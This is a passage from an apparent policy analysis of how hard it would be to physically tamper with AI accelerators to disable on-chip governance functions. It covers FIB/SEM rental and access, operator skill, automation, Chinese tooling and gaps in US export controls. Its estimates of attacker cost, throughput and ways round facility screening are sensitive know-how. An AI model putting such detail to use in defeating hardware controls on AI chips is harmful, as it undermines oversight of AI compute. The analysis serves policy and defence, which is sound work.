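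That $7,200 is a poor guide to the cost of attacking an accelerator, because the target was a 60 nm FPGA whose clock the researchers could stop. A 5 nm-class chip would probably take many more attempts. Two hundred hours at $300 an hour would cost $60,000, and that rate may have risen since 2020.

SEM time is cheaper. NC State charges companies $158 an hour without an operator, and Sun Yat-sen University (2025) in Guangzhou charges outsiders 200 yuan, or about $28. In Taiwan, National Chung Hsing University (2024) charged industrial customers NT$2,000, about $60, with staff running the microscope. Saint Mary's University's *User Fees* lists the equivalent price in Halifax, Canada, as C$65 from April 2026.

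At the SEM speed assumed earlier, imaging one layer of a whole accelerator takes about 89 hours, which would cost about $14,000 at NC State's company rate. Ten layers would cost about $140,000. This is a minimum for someone renting at that rate, because an ordinary shared SEM probably couldn't keep up that speed or position the chip accurately enough. For a single block of one square millimetre, the SEM rental would be negligible.

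### Commercial laboratories

Commercial laboratories sell finished work more often than machine time, and they usually quote a price for each job. Integrated Service Technology (iST), a Taiwanese firm, offers services ranging from circuit debugging to reliability tests. In Japan, Eurofins FQL's *LSI circuit correction* advertises FIB edits on chips from 28 nm upwards and accepts orders for a single piece. EAG Laboratories offers edits at 7 nm.

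EAG Laboratories says an edit costs "a small fraction" of a new lot of wafers. A lot usually contains 25 wafers, and an advanced wafer costs well over $10,000, so a small fraction could still be a large bill. MSE Supplies' *Focused Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* lists a retail price of $3,284.95 for FIB work but doesn't specify how much work that includes. For the same amount, a company could hire NC State's machine and operator for about seven hours.

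Cheap services may not be suitable for accelerators. A chip-analysis centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology charges HK$160 to HK$920 (about $20 to $120) to open a package, according to its *Equipment List* (2024). But the centre warns that it can't successfully open ball-grid packages by hand, and accelerators usually come in packages of that general kind. Its chemical stripping service handles chips with no more than two metal layers.

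### Getting access

An outside customer usually starts by contacting the facility's staff. Under Caltech's *Full Service Rates*, the customer emails a description of the project and its timing. Staff review it and send an estimate, and work starts once the customer issues a purchase order. Caltech adds a $340 administrative fee to each transaction.

Customers who want to run a machine themselves have to show that they won't damage it. UBC requires them to complete its training or demonstrate competence, and only suitably skilled users can work there outside normal hours. Westlake University lets people on campus book its plasma FIB after training and a test, but outsiders can only send in samples for staff to process. UC Merced (2026) admits outside users on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 4:30 p.m.

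Some laboratories take bookings through their own calendars, while Taiwan has a national platform for booking semiconductor equipment. One of the machines on it is a Zeiss dual-beam made in 2025, which can take whole 8-inch wafers, according to National Tsing Hua University's *焦離子束電子束掃瞄式微結構製造系統 (FIB-SEM)*. Adelaide University may charge the full price if a customer cancels a booking with less than 24 hours' notice.

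Facilities normally want to know what a sample is made of, because one that gives off gas can contaminate the vacuum chamber. They have less reason to ask who designed a chip. UBC's published conditions cover billing, training and out-of-hours work, but don't mention where samples come from. User agreements may be stricter. Many American universities also check outside customers against government lists of restricted parties, which would stop a sanctioned company that applied in its own name but probably not a front company or a researcher with a respectable employer.

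A request to rewire a chip would not necessarily look odd either. NIST lists circuit editing among the uses of the dual-beams in its shared facility, one of which has needles for electrical measurements. A commercial laboratory is more likely to become suspicious, since its engineers normally work from the customer's layout file. Someone who brings an Nvidia accelerator without its layout file would have to explain why, though a company might say it suspects the chip is counterfeit.

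### What rental does not buy

Renting gives an attacker little secrecy. An operator sees every image on the screen, and the facility keeps booking records and often copies of the data. A commercial laboratory will usually sign a confidentiality agreement, but its staff still know what they worked on and could report it. An attacker who works alone at night avoids the operator, but the facility still has a record of the visit.

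A renter also gets the machine as the facility has set it up. The dual-beam at National Tsing Hua University has gases for depositing platinum and carbon, so it can lay down a conductor but not an insulator. NIST's machines can deposit both conductors and insulators, and they have gases that speed up cutting in particular materials. A dedicated circuit-edit machine from Thermo Fisher adds two gas nozzles that work at once and a proprietary set of gases. A customer can choose among facilities but is unlikely to persuade one to fit new gases, change the control software or leave a half-finished chip in the chamber for a week.

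Paying by the hour also discourages experiments. An owner can spend months on failed attempts and pay only for the ruined chips and staff time, whereas a renter pays for every hour and has to stop when someone else has booked the machine. At NC State's company rate, 2,000 hours with an operator would cost $894,000, about half the price of a new plasma FIB. Renting therefore suits someone who already knows what to cut, while a state that expects to spend years learning to defeat successive generations of chips would probably buy its own machines.

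## How much depends on skilled operators, and how much can be automated?

Software already does much of the routine imaging and slicing in failure-analysis laboratories, but rewiring an advanced chip still depends on an experienced operator. An attacker who buys or rents a FIB therefore also has to find a skilled operator. The difficulty of finding one depends on how long the skill takes to learn and how much of the work software can do.

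### What an experienced operator knows

Most of the basics of circuit edit are in print. In *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, Akerson (2023), a manager at Thermo Fisher, names two underlying skills, handling the ion beam and choosing the gases. He says that someone who has one can learn the other fairly easily, but that becoming an expert takes time and practice.

Operators get better with practice at judging when to stop a cut. Electronic Device Failure Analysis explains that metals give off many more electrons under the beam than insulators do, so the signal jumps when the beam reaches a wire and drops when it has cut through. The change is easy to see on a thick upper wire, but harder to see at the bottom of a deep, narrow hole, where few electrons escape. An operator who reacts late damages whatever lies below. EAG Laboratories wrote that recognising when to stop takes a high level of skill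 and a knowledge of how the factory built the chip. Copper makes it harder because its crystals are difficult to remove evenly.

Ions also carry electric charge. Where the chip can't drain this charge away, the charge deflects the beam and the cut misses its target. Anyone can follow the advice in Electronic Device Failure Analysis to ground the chip well. It is harder to notice that the image has begun to shift and to tell whether charge or slow mechanical drift is the cause.

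The chip also has to survive being opened and thinned, because one that fails during this work can't be recovered. An accelerator is a bad chip to learn on, because thinning 800 square millimetres of silicon evenly without cracking it is much harder than thinning a small die.

The analyst must also decide what to do next. Many steps destroy something, so an analyst who strips a layer too early loses every measurement that depended on it. Semitracks, an American training firm, calls knowing which techniques to use in which order "the hallmark of a mature product analyst". A factory analyst can plan an edit with the chip's designer, as Akerson's article advises, because the designer knows which obstructing wires the operator can safely cut. An attacker without the design files doesn't have that help.

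### How long the skill takes to learn

Classroom training in failure analysis is short. Semitracks' *Failure and Yield Analysis* covers the whole subject in four days, with focused ion beams taught on the fourth alongside four other techniques and some case histories. ASM International's *An Introduction to the FIB* (2025) was a talk for beginners at a trade symposium, although its summary calls circuit edit "highly specialized". The industry has also been trying to write its skills down for decades. Henderson (1997) reported in *Computer-Based Training for Failure Analysis* that Sandia had built a computer course because the amount of information was beginning to overwhelm analysts.

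Nobody seems to have measured how much further practice operators need. A job advert on iitjobs for a FIB/SEM engineer in Austin, Texas, lists as qualifications at least five years in failure analysis or materials characterisation and the "ability to perceive device structures in three dimensions". One engineer whom Thermo Fisher Scientific invited to speak about circuit edit through the back of advanced chips had more than ten years' experience in failure analysis.

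Learning to make routine cuts and images on a dual-beam probably takes a few months, and learning to edit advanced chips reliably probably takes about five years. The first estimate fits with universities letting newcomers run their machines after some training. The second is based on one job advert and one person's career, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because employers ask for more experience than a job needs and people learn faster beside an expert.

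### A comparison with nuclear and biological weapons

Tacit knowledge is the part of a skill that people can't write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends on it so much that, if nobody passed it on to a new generation, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Later builders would have to reinvent them instead of copying them.

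The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for the importance of skilled people. Dennis wrote in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for a CIA journal, that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and had only 50 designers at the height of the Cold War. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, its staff had all the documents from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed.

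But Dennis concluded that missing tacit knowledge probably wouldn't stop a programme, though it would cause more early failures, higher costs and delays. Even with documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union had to rediscover much of the practical skill, but it still tested an atomic bomb after four years.

An American experiment in the 1960s supports the same conclusion. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore hired three young physicists because of their ignorance of weapons. Using only unclassified information, they produced a design in three person-years that experts apparently found credible. They never had to build it, though, and most of the tacit knowledge is needed for building.

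The usual example from biological weapons is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, which sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993 and caused no known infections. Its members had used a harmless vaccine strain and had trouble with the sprayer. The attack failed partly because they lacked practical skill and partly because they used the wrong material, so the case is weaker evidence for the importance of skill than people often claim.

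The comparison with weapons designers exaggerates how hard it is to find a FIB operator. Failure analysis is a civilian trade that every large chipmaker practises, so a front company can advertise for an operator, which a country seeking a weapons designer can't do. Operators also learn faster, because they see within hours whether an edit worked and can practise on scrap chips, while a weapons designer had to wait for the next test.

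The comparison with nuclear weapons design fits better at the hardest end of the work. Few people can edit the lower layers of a 5 nm-class chip, and they learned to do it with the maker's help. No factory has reason to practise finding and disabling a governance function, so even a team of experienced analysts would be doing something new to them. Livermore's first designers were in a similar position because they were trying designs quite unlike those of Los Alamos.

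Machines can also take over work that once required a skilled operator. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, and later any laboratory could buy a machine that did the job.

### What software already does

Automation began with scripts and recipes. An engineer works out the cuts for one structure, and the machine finds a landmark on each new sample and repeats the cuts. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Learning Center* lists automated defect analysis on a dual-beam and a new version of AutoTEM, the company's software for preparing TEM slices, with an AI welding feature. This shows only that such features are on sale. In a factory that cuts thousands of similar slices, a recipe soon saves more time than it took to write, whereas an attacker facing an unfamiliar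 chip has to write one from scratch.

A software system described in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* can also warn a junior engineer who picks steps in the wrong order and suggest a better sequence.

Machine-learning tools that look for defects tend to be narrow. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes one at the German chipmaker Infineon that finds voids in a chip's plastic packaging from acoustic images. The engineers trained it on a single type of package, and it warns users when an image is incompatible.

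That tool is one of several that an AI agent at Infineon can use to answer engineers' questions, though the agent doesn't run instruments. Dobrovsky and colleagues tested the agent on 15 questions in more than 2,000 runs with different settings, and the best setting averaged 3.6 out of 5. Mixtral, the language model behind the best-scoring agent, also graded the answers, and no engineers took part in the evaluation. The agent searches Infineon's records of past jobs, which an outsider wouldn't have.

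*SemiFA* (2026) describes agents that draft failure-analysis reports. It claims to be the first to apply such agents to failure analysis, although the Infineon work appeared ten months earlier.

### AI agents at the controls

The clearest comparison between AI agents and people is *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026). They built simulators of eight instruments and had 12 AI systems attempt 96 steps of work on them, twice each. On the 20 FIB steps, the best system scored 67.5 per cent and people scored 80 per cent. The gap was smaller on the SEM steps, at 87.5 against 91.7 per cent.

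GPT-5.5 did much worse on whole jobs. It tried each instrument's full workflow ten times and succeeded in 26.3 per cent of runs on average, with no successes on the SEM or the FIB. An agent would need to get each step right about 97 per cent of the time to finish half of its 20-step jobs, assuming the steps are independent, and GPT-5.5 managed 65 per cent on the FIB. The simulated job was an ordinary cross-section of a silicon wafer, which is far simpler than a circuit edit, and simulators leave out the drift and faults of real machines. However, stronger general models have come out since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

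Agents have done better on real instruments when the task was well defined. *AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) automated a Hitachi SEM at the University of Toronto. A person loads the samples, sets the beam, marks each sample's location and chooses how many images to take. The software then aligns and focuses the microscope and chooses where to zoom in, favouring spots that look different from earlier ones and spots where the coarse view poorly predicts the fine detail. Choosing spots by the second criterion consistently revealed more varied and rarer structures than choosing at random.

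Random choice is a weak baseline, and a human microscopist would have been a better comparison. The software also surveys unknown materials, whereas someone mapping a circuit needs images of every part of it. But the ability to focus and move without supervision would help with any imaging job that runs for days.

*PACE-SIMS* (2026) comes closer to the judgements a FIB operator makes. An AI agent spent 8.1 hours running an instrument that digs into a thin film with an ion beam and identifies the atoms that come off. It made 35 measurements, of which 24 were planned, six were for tuning and quality control, and five were repeats to correct a problem. When one sample gave 48 data points across the film instead of the required 50 to 60, the agent adjusted the beam's digging time. When the ion source cut out, it discarded the result and measured again at a spare location. It could also refer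 a decision to the operator.

That is feedback control on a real ion-beam machine, but the samples were films with room for another attempt. A circuit edit often has a single target, and a failed attempt can ruin the chip.

*TEM Agent* (2025), which connected a language model to a transmission electron microscope, concluded that dedicated software would probably outperform any agent in the near term. It also called experienced human operators irreplaceable and noted that they gain their experience by running the microscope manually. If software takes over the routine work, junior staff will get less of this practice, and the supply of experts could shrink even as more people become able to do the simple jobs.

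### What automation would change for an attacker

So far, automation works best on jobs that repeat often and have plenty of past examples. It therefore helps an attacker little with the first attack on a new design, apart from the long hours of imaging. It could help much more with repeating the attack on other units, because once an expert has found an edit that works, every chip of that design has the same target, as a factory's samples do.

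Suppose an edit takes a full eight-hour day. An operator working 220 days a year would need about 45 years to edit 10,000 chips. If software let one operator look after four FIBs, the same job would take that person about 11 years, or a team of 11 with 44 FIBs about one year. Automation would then reduce the operator time per chip but not the machine time, and the number of FIBs would matter more than the number of experts.

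Automation would also change security ratings. Of the 32 points that the hypothetical accelerator attack earned under ENISA's rules, four were for needing an expert to repeat it. If good software let a proficient operator repeat it instead, the total would fall to 30 and the chip's rating would drop from "high" to "moderate". This is a projection, because no public study has shown that software can repeat a circuit edit on a 5 nm-class chip without an expert watching.

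### Who has the skill, and where

There is no public count of the people who work in failure analysis. The chip industry employs more than two million people worldwide, so if one in a hundred worked in failure analysis, which is a guess, there would be about 20,000 of them. Far fewer can edit chips below 10 nm, probably hundreds.

Skilled operators work wherever companies make, design or package advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan, China, Israel and parts of Europe and Southeast Asia. One of the field's two best-known symposia held its thirtieth meeting in Penang, Malaysia, in 2023. Infineon did its AI work near Munich with a university in Austria.

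People with these skills change employers fairly freely. The engineer Or Haimson, who spoke about editing chips from the back, worked at Intel's Fab 28 in Israel and at the memory maker Micron before joining Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs its AI accelerators. Henderson worked for Intel and Honeywell, spent 16 years at Sandia, and now heads Semitracks, which sells training in these skills. Senior engineers also move between countries. Liang Mong-song, a process-development engineer, went from TSMC in Taiwan to Samsung in South Korea and then to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

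Skilled operators take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. In electronics assembly, a related trade, a columnist for I-Connect007 described customers who ran into the same problem again years later because the engineer who had solved it had lost his job. A confidentiality agreement can protect the old employer's files and recipes, but the new employer still gets someone who knows when to stop a cut. Some export rules restrict teaching such skills to foreign nationals, but a company that hires an engineer who already has them doesn't need to train one.

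## What can Chinese laboratories buy, and what can China make itself?

Chinese laboratories have bought large numbers of foreign electron microscopes and at least several dual-beam systems, and Chinese companies now make their own versions of both. There is much less evidence of Chinese machines that rewire circuits or probe running transistors, and an invasive attack on a governed chip depends more on these machines than on microscopes and dual-beam systems.

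### Foreign machines already in China

China imported 300 TEMs in 2022 for 3 billion yuan (about $416 million, or $1.4 million each), according to a Guangzhou Daily figure that the South China Morning Post relayed. The newspaper also cited an estimate of $825 million for the world market that year, which would mean that China bought half of it. That share is doubtful because estimates of the electron microscope market differ by a factor of three, but the count of 300 doesn't depend on them.

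Britain's competition regulator estimated that an electron microscope lasts about ten years. If China imported between 150 and 300 TEMs in each of the past ten years, it now has between 1,500 and 3,000. A lack of money has probably not slowed purchases since 2022. China's spending on research and development rose from 2.44 trillion yuan in 2020 to 3.93 trillion in 2025, according to Zhitong Finance's *A-share subscription* (2026).

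The best evidence on FIBs comes from individual purchases. Westlake University, a private university in Hangzhou, bought three dual-beam systems. The first, a Zeiss model with a femtosecond laser, dates from August 2022, according to the university's *聚焦离子束扫描电子显微镜(FIB)*. The university bought a gallium machine from Thermo Fisher in January 2023. In November 2024 it bought Thermo Fisher's Helios 5 Hydra, the plasma FIB that it now rents out, which can switch between xenon, argon, oxygen and nitrogen ions. The last two purchases came after the United States imposed its broad controls on chip technology for China in October 2022.

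Less prominent universities also want good machines. In 2025 Fujian University of Technology's *聚焦离子束双束扫描电镜（FIB）技术参数* specified a dual-beam for studying ceramics, steel and aluminium alloys. The ion beam had to resolve 2.5 nanometres, which matches Westlake's gallium Helios and would rule out Westlake's Zeiss, specified at 3 nanometres.

About 115 Chinese universities belonged to Project 211, a former government scheme for funding leading universities. If each has one to three dual-beams, together they own 115 to 345. Chipmakers, state institutes and commercial laboratories own others, so a reasonable guess is that China has several hundred, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Editing 10,000 chips a year would take about 45 FIBs, but most of the university machines are general-purpose instruments that many people share, so only a fraction would be suitable and available.

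SEMs are cheaper and much more common, and the country probably has many thousands of them.

Customs data is a poor way to check these guesses, because international customs codes put all electron microscopes under one heading and imports often arrive from a country other than the seller's own. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues* reports that Chinese customs recorded only $2 billion of direct shipments of chipmaking equipment from the United States in 2025, the lowest figure since 2017, while the American companies Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together booked close to $19 billion of sales in China. Imports from Singapore and Malaysia rose over the same year. A count of microscopes imported from the United States would also miss both of Westlake's Thermo Fisher machines, because Westlake lists their country of manufacture as the Czech Republic.

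Foreign equipment makers were still marketing to Chinese buyers this year. DIGITIMES reported that Tescan promoted a plasma FIB at the SEMICON China trade fair, along with an improved gallium column that the company says prepares TEM samples up to 40 per cent faster under specific conditions. These promotions do not establish which of the machines a company may lawfully sell to China.

### Who in China has the skill

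China has said openly that it wants to make these instruments. In 2018 Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper affiliated with the science ministry, listed TEMs among 35 "choke point" technologies that China had to develop. The list reflects industrial policy and is weak evidence of a programme like IARPA's to map and edit other people's chips. For individual organisations, the evidence is either a known laboratory or an inference from their other work.

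| Body | Relevant work | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CEPREI, a state institute in Guangzhou that tests the reliability of electronics | Analyses failed components as part of its public business | Known laboratory; skill on advanced chips inferred |
| China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, Beijing | Certifies the security of products, including chips | Known evaluator; invasive work inferred |
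| Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Develop chip processes and electron microscopes | Known laboratories; attacks on protected chips inferred |
| China Academy of Engineering Physics | Designs nuclear weapons | Inference from its role |
| SMIC | Makes 7 nm-class chips | Strong inference from industry |
| Huawei | Designs phone processors and AI accelerators | Inference from industry |
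| Wintech Nano, Suzhou | Sells failure analysis, including nanoprobing | Known laboratory, by its own account |
| Cellixsoft, Beijing | Sells circuit reverse engineering and software for it | Known firm; newest node unclear |

The inference is strongest for SMIC, because a foundry can't sell 7 nm chips for long without finding out why so many of them fail. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company develops transmission electron microscope for chipmaking industry* assumes that SMIC already uses TEMs to improve the yield of its second-generation 7 nm process. SMIC's analysts therefore probably have most of the equipment and working practices needed to attack a 5 nm-class accelerator, but they don't have Nvidia's design files.

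Zhitong Finance's summary of the prospectus of CIQTEK, an instrument maker in Hefei, lists the China Academy of Engineering Physics as a customer. The academy is the nearest Chinese counterpart to Sandia, the American weapons laboratory. CIQTEK also sells quantum sensors and spectrometers, so the academy may have bought something unrelated to chips.

Western researchers have linked the evaluation centre in Beijing to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If they are right, people who look for weaknesses in chips work alongside people who would want to exploit those weaknesses. China certifies products under its own version of the Common Criteria, so the small number of Chinese laboratories on European licence lists is a poor guide to what this centre can do.

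### Domestic TEMs

Until 2024 China depended entirely on imported TEMs. Since then, Chinese developers have announced four models.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Voltage | Finest detail claimed | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH-F120 | Bioland Laboratory, Guangzhou | January 2024 | 120 kV | No figure at launch | CIQTEK makes it and lists it for sale |
| BZ-F200 | Bozhon Instrument, Suzhou | 2025 | 200 kV | No figure in its parent's filing | One shipped in December 2025 |
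| TEM-F200 | CIQTEK | October 2026 | 200 kV | 0.1 nm | CIQTEK says it is ready to deliver |
| TH-F120C | Bioland and partners | November 2026 | 120 kV | 0.23 nm | Developers showed images at the launch |

The TH-F120 was launched with claims that it was brighter and steadier than imported microscopes, but Tom's Hardware noted that no specifications were given. It did become a product, and CIQTEK (2026) lists it in a sales brochure with seven other electron microscopes.

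The best evidence of a delivered Bozhon machine is a January 2026 filing to the Shanghai Stock Exchange by Bozhon Precision, the company that set up Bozhon Instrument in 2020. According to the filing, the first BZ-F200 left the factory for a customer on 14 December 2025. The exchange had asked the parent how the BZ-F200 compared with competitors' machines and how many orders the microscope firm had, because the parent was giving up control of the firm to a vehicle run by one of its own former supervisors. The vehicle paid 30.9 million yuan, about the price of three imported TEMs. An outside buyer might have paid a different amount, but the price doesn't suggest that anyone expected the BZ-F200 to replace imports soon.

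CIQTEK's TEM-F200 has the most impressive figures. UA.News' *CIQTEK unveils 200-kilovolt TEM-F200 microscope in China* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, gives its information limit as 0.1 nanometres, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for Thermo Fisher's and JEOL's 200-kilovolt models. The information limit is the finest detail that leaves any trace in the image. The TEM-F200's point resolution, the smallest gap between two objects that it can show directly, is 0.25 nanometres. *Китай запустил серийный выпуск электронного микроскопа с разрешением 0,1 нм*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, warns against treating the 0.1-nanometre figure as a general measure of precision.

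These are the maker's figures for a new machine. A failure-analysis laboratory also needs a microscope that stays stable for days, produces images with little attention from the operator and comes with spare parts. Buyers will need a year or two to find out whether the TEM-F200 meets these needs. The comparison also leaves out the 300-kilovolt microscopes at the top of the foreign makers' ranges.

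The TH-F120C has the least to do with chips. It is a cryo-TEM, which images frozen samples, and Global Times (2026) says it is for studying proteins, viruses and advanced materials. Its developers say they made every critical part themselves, including the electron gun, the high-voltage supply and a camera that detects electrons directly. Foreign TEM makers have depended on the American firm Gatan for some parts of this kind, so a Chinese camera could be useful in later microscopes for chipmakers.

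This progress doesn't help an attacker much, because China's most visible success has been with the machine an attacker needs least.

### Domestic SEMs

SEMs matter more, because an attacker without the layout needs one to map the chip, and Chinese SEMs are close to foreign ones. CIQTEK (2026) claims that its SEM5000X resolves 0.6 nanometres at 15 kilovolts and 1.0 nanometre at 1 kilovolt. Westlake University's *聚焦离子束-电子束双束电镜-飞行时间二次离子质谱联用系统(FIB-SEM-TOF-SIMS)* lists resolutions of 0.6 and 0.7 nanometres at the same voltages for the electron column on its gallium Helios.

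The Chinese microscope is therefore as sharp with a high-energy beam and somewhat blurrier with a low-energy one, but one-nanometre resolution is still more than enough to trace 15-nanometre wires. Imaging speed is more of a constraint than resolution when mapping a whole accelerator, and CIQTEK's brochure also lists a high-speed SEM, the HEM6000.

Huiran Microelectronics makes a different kind of SEM for chip factories. It measures the width of lines on a wafer after lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern, and handles 300-millimetre wafers on 14 and 22 nm production lines. According to iXBT's *Китай создал «маленький литограф» для 14-нм чипов*, Huiran says that several of its measuring tools already run steadily in customers' mass production. This is a stronger claim than being ready to deliver, but it doesn't include the customers' names or which tools they use.

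Huiran also says its image-processing software makes a single scan look almost as good as an average of 64 scans. Averaging 64 scans normally cuts random noise by a factor of eight, so getting a similar image from one scan would save a lot of beam time. The company expects more than a tenfold gain in efficiency on the steps concerned.

Someone mapping a chip would want the same saving but run a bigger risk. Software trained on ordinary patterns may add a plausible wire that isn't there. That error barely affects an average line width, but in a circuit diagram it can change what the circuit does.

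### A Chinese dual-beam

CIQTEK sells two gallium dual-beams, the DB500 and the newer DB550. In an article about the DB550, CIQTEK reports using it to prepare TEM slices from 5 nm chips, with the transistors' thin fins intact and "zero amorphization", meaning no damage to the crystal. Zero is hard to believe, since a gallium beam always does some damage. The claim about the fins is more plausible, and a machine that makes such slices well has a finely controlled beam.

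Slicing is easier than circuit edit because the analyst can destroy everything around the slice and, if the cut goes wrong, start again on another transistor. CIQTEK advertises the DB550 for preparing specimens and finding defects.

CIQTEK also offers the DB550 with a loading system for whole 8-inch (200-millimetre) wafers. Factories make advanced chips on 300-millimetre wafers, so this option is aimed at makers of older chips. An attacker starts with a finished chip and doesn't need it.

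There is limited evidence that CIQTEK's dual-beams are used outside the company. CIQTEK describes one in use in the laboratory it runs with the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, but the company grew out of that university. Peking University's profile *CIQTEK*, on a conference site, mentions hundreds of microscope systems delivered, but that total covers all types and countries. The company says its instruments have gone to more than 80 leading universities and 150 research institutes. Its best-known corporate customers include the display maker BOE and the carmaker BYD, but no manufacturer of advanced chips.

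CIQTEK at least has the means to improve its machines. Its revenue nearly doubled from 340 million yuan in 2023 to 666 million (about $93 million) in 2025, while its annual loss shrank from 146 million yuan to under 6 million. The 2025 revenue covers all its instruments and is about half of what Tescan expected for that year. CIQTEK listed on the Shanghai exchange on 11 August 2026, according to China Securities Journal (2026), which describes it mainly as a quantum technology company.

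### Machines for editing and probing

CIQTEK's microscope range consists of gallium FIB systems, TEMs and three kinds of SEM. It doesn't include a plasma FIB, a FIB built for circuit edit, a nanoprober or a laser probing station. Smaller Chinese firms may make some of these machines or parts of them, but with far less publicity than each new TEM gets.

For bulk removal and delayering, Chinese laboratories can use imported plasma FIBs such as Westlake's. A gallium beam is a reasonable substitute when the block is small, but it is slow over large areas. By the rule of thumb for silicon, a gallium beam at full current takes a little over an hour to remove ten micrometres from a square 100 micrometres on a side.

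Nanoprobing is the least clear case. At an electronics fair in Shanghai in April 2025, Wintech Nano promoted nanoprobing that it said it had developed itself, according to the Chinese chip-industry site Laoyaoba (2025). The company says the method can measure single transistors and wires and find tiny defects in chips made on advanced processes. This is good evidence that a Chinese customer can buy the service, but weak evidence that China makes the machine, because a laboratory can develop its own methods on an imported nanoprober. Needle positioners for an SEM would, however, be much easier for a Chinese firm to make than a TEM.

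Chinese universities already own machines that can do some circuit editing. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Dual-beam focused ion beam system(FIB)* lists work on circuits among the uses of a Zeiss dual-beam in a shared facility. A dedicated circuit-edit machine, which only Thermo Fisher makes, can do much more on an advanced chip.

The gap in China's domestic production therefore appears widest in dedicated circuit-edit FIBs and laser probing stations, and narrower in plasma FIBs, because a gallium FIB can do some of the same work. Chinese laboratories may still have imported machines. SMIC and Huawei need to find faults in running chips, which usually requires a laser station, and they have had many years to buy stations from Japan, the United States and Singapore. How many they have is not public.

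China went from its first domestic TEM to a 200-kilovolt model offered for series delivery in less than three years. A circuit-edit FIB could take longer because the market is small. Biologists, steelmakers and chemists all buy TEMs, so a new maker can earn back its costs from many kinds of customer, but only companies that design, make or analyse chips want a circuit-edit FIB. A Chinese maker would probably need the state or a large chip company to pay for the development. Either might do so if it could no longer buy the foreign machine.

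## Which of these machines do export control lists cover?

Only one machine that an invasive attacker might use has its own strict entry on the American export control list, an SEM built to image large areas of a chip with very accurate positioning. Ion beams, nanoprobers and laser probing stations are either in a much weaker part of the list or not on it. This helps explain how Westlake University could buy a plasma FIB two years after the United States imposed its broad chip controls on China.

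### How the American list works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Its Commerce Control List gives each type of item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3B903, for example, 3 means electronics, B means test, inspection and production equipment, and the last three digits identify the entry. Goods that come under BIS's rules but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most buyers can get them without a licence.

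Each entry gives its reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and the exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries. In the August 2026 text of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, entry 3A901, which covers certain chips that work near absolute zero, has a national security control for every country. Entry 3A991, which includes many ordinary microprocessors, has only an anti-terrorism control, which requires a licence for a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, but not for China.

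An entry's last three digits show which group it belongs to. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) reserves 900 to 979 for controls that the United States shares with allies outside the formal treaty-like regimes. Numbers from 990 to 999 are for controls that the United States imposes alone, mostly against terrorism. Entries 3B903 and 3B992 therefore have very different consequences, although they look alike.

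### The one strictly controlled microscope

BIS created 3B903 in September 2024. It covers SEMs designed for imaging semiconductor devices or integrated circuits, but only if they meet all six of these conditions:

- The stage that carries the chip is accurate to better than 30 nanometres.
- The machine measures the stage's position by laser interferometry, which tracks movement through the interference between light waves.
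- It calibrates positions inside each image against a laser interferometer too.
- It can collect and store images of more than 200 million pixels.
- Neighbouring fields of view overlap by less than 5 per cent in both directions.
- The "stitching overlap" between fields is less than 50 nanometres.

These conditions describe a machine that photographs a chip in large tiles and can place each tile without matching it to its neighbours. The 30-nanometre limit is about the distance from one wire to the next in the densest layer of a 5 nm-class chip. At 5 nanometres a pixel, a square image of 200 million pixels is about 70 micrometres on a side, and one layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would need 160,000 of them. The last condition is hard to interpret. Five per cent of a 70-micrometre field is 3,500 nanometres, so a 50-nanometre limit would make the previous condition pointless unless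 BIS meant the limit to apply to the error in joining two images.

BIS said it controlled specialised SEMs because they "can be used to reverse engineer integrated circuits and perform chip design recovery". It wanted to protect the chip designs of the United States and other supplier countries from copying. It did not mention security functions, though someone looking for a governance function on a chip also needs to recover the design.

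Of the machines described earlier, Raith's chip-imaging SEM is the closest match. Raith's *Process Control* advertises an interferometer-driven stage and optional conversion of images to design files. A multi-beam SEM might also qualify, depending on how it measures its stage's position.

Most SEMs don't meet every condition in 3B903. Thermo Fisher offers the Verios 5 on its Chinese website. This SEM resolves details smaller than a nanometre and has a piezo stage, which is moved by crystals that change length under a voltage. Such a microscope falls outside 3B903 unless it also measures the stage's position by laser interferometry. The entry has no condition on resolution.

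Someone with an ordinary SEM can make up for a less accurate stage by overlapping the images more and using software to match the shared features. An overlap of 10 per cent in each direction requires about 23 per cent more images, so at the speed assumed earlier, one layer of a whole accelerator would take about 4.6 days instead of 3.7. Matching is less reliable across large memory blocks, where every part looks the same, so a laser-guided stage is worth having for a full map.

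Some machines are hard to classify. *The tariff classification of a hybrid EBL-SEM electron beam lithography system* (2025), a US customs ruling, concerns Raith's Pioneer Two, which writes circuit patterns with an electron beam, also works as an SEM, and has a laser interferometer stage. Customs put it under the tariff code for chipmaking machines, so a count of imported microscopes would miss it. Tariff codes don't determine export status, so an exporter would have to decide separately whether such a hybrid was "designed for imaging" chips.

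### Software and know-how

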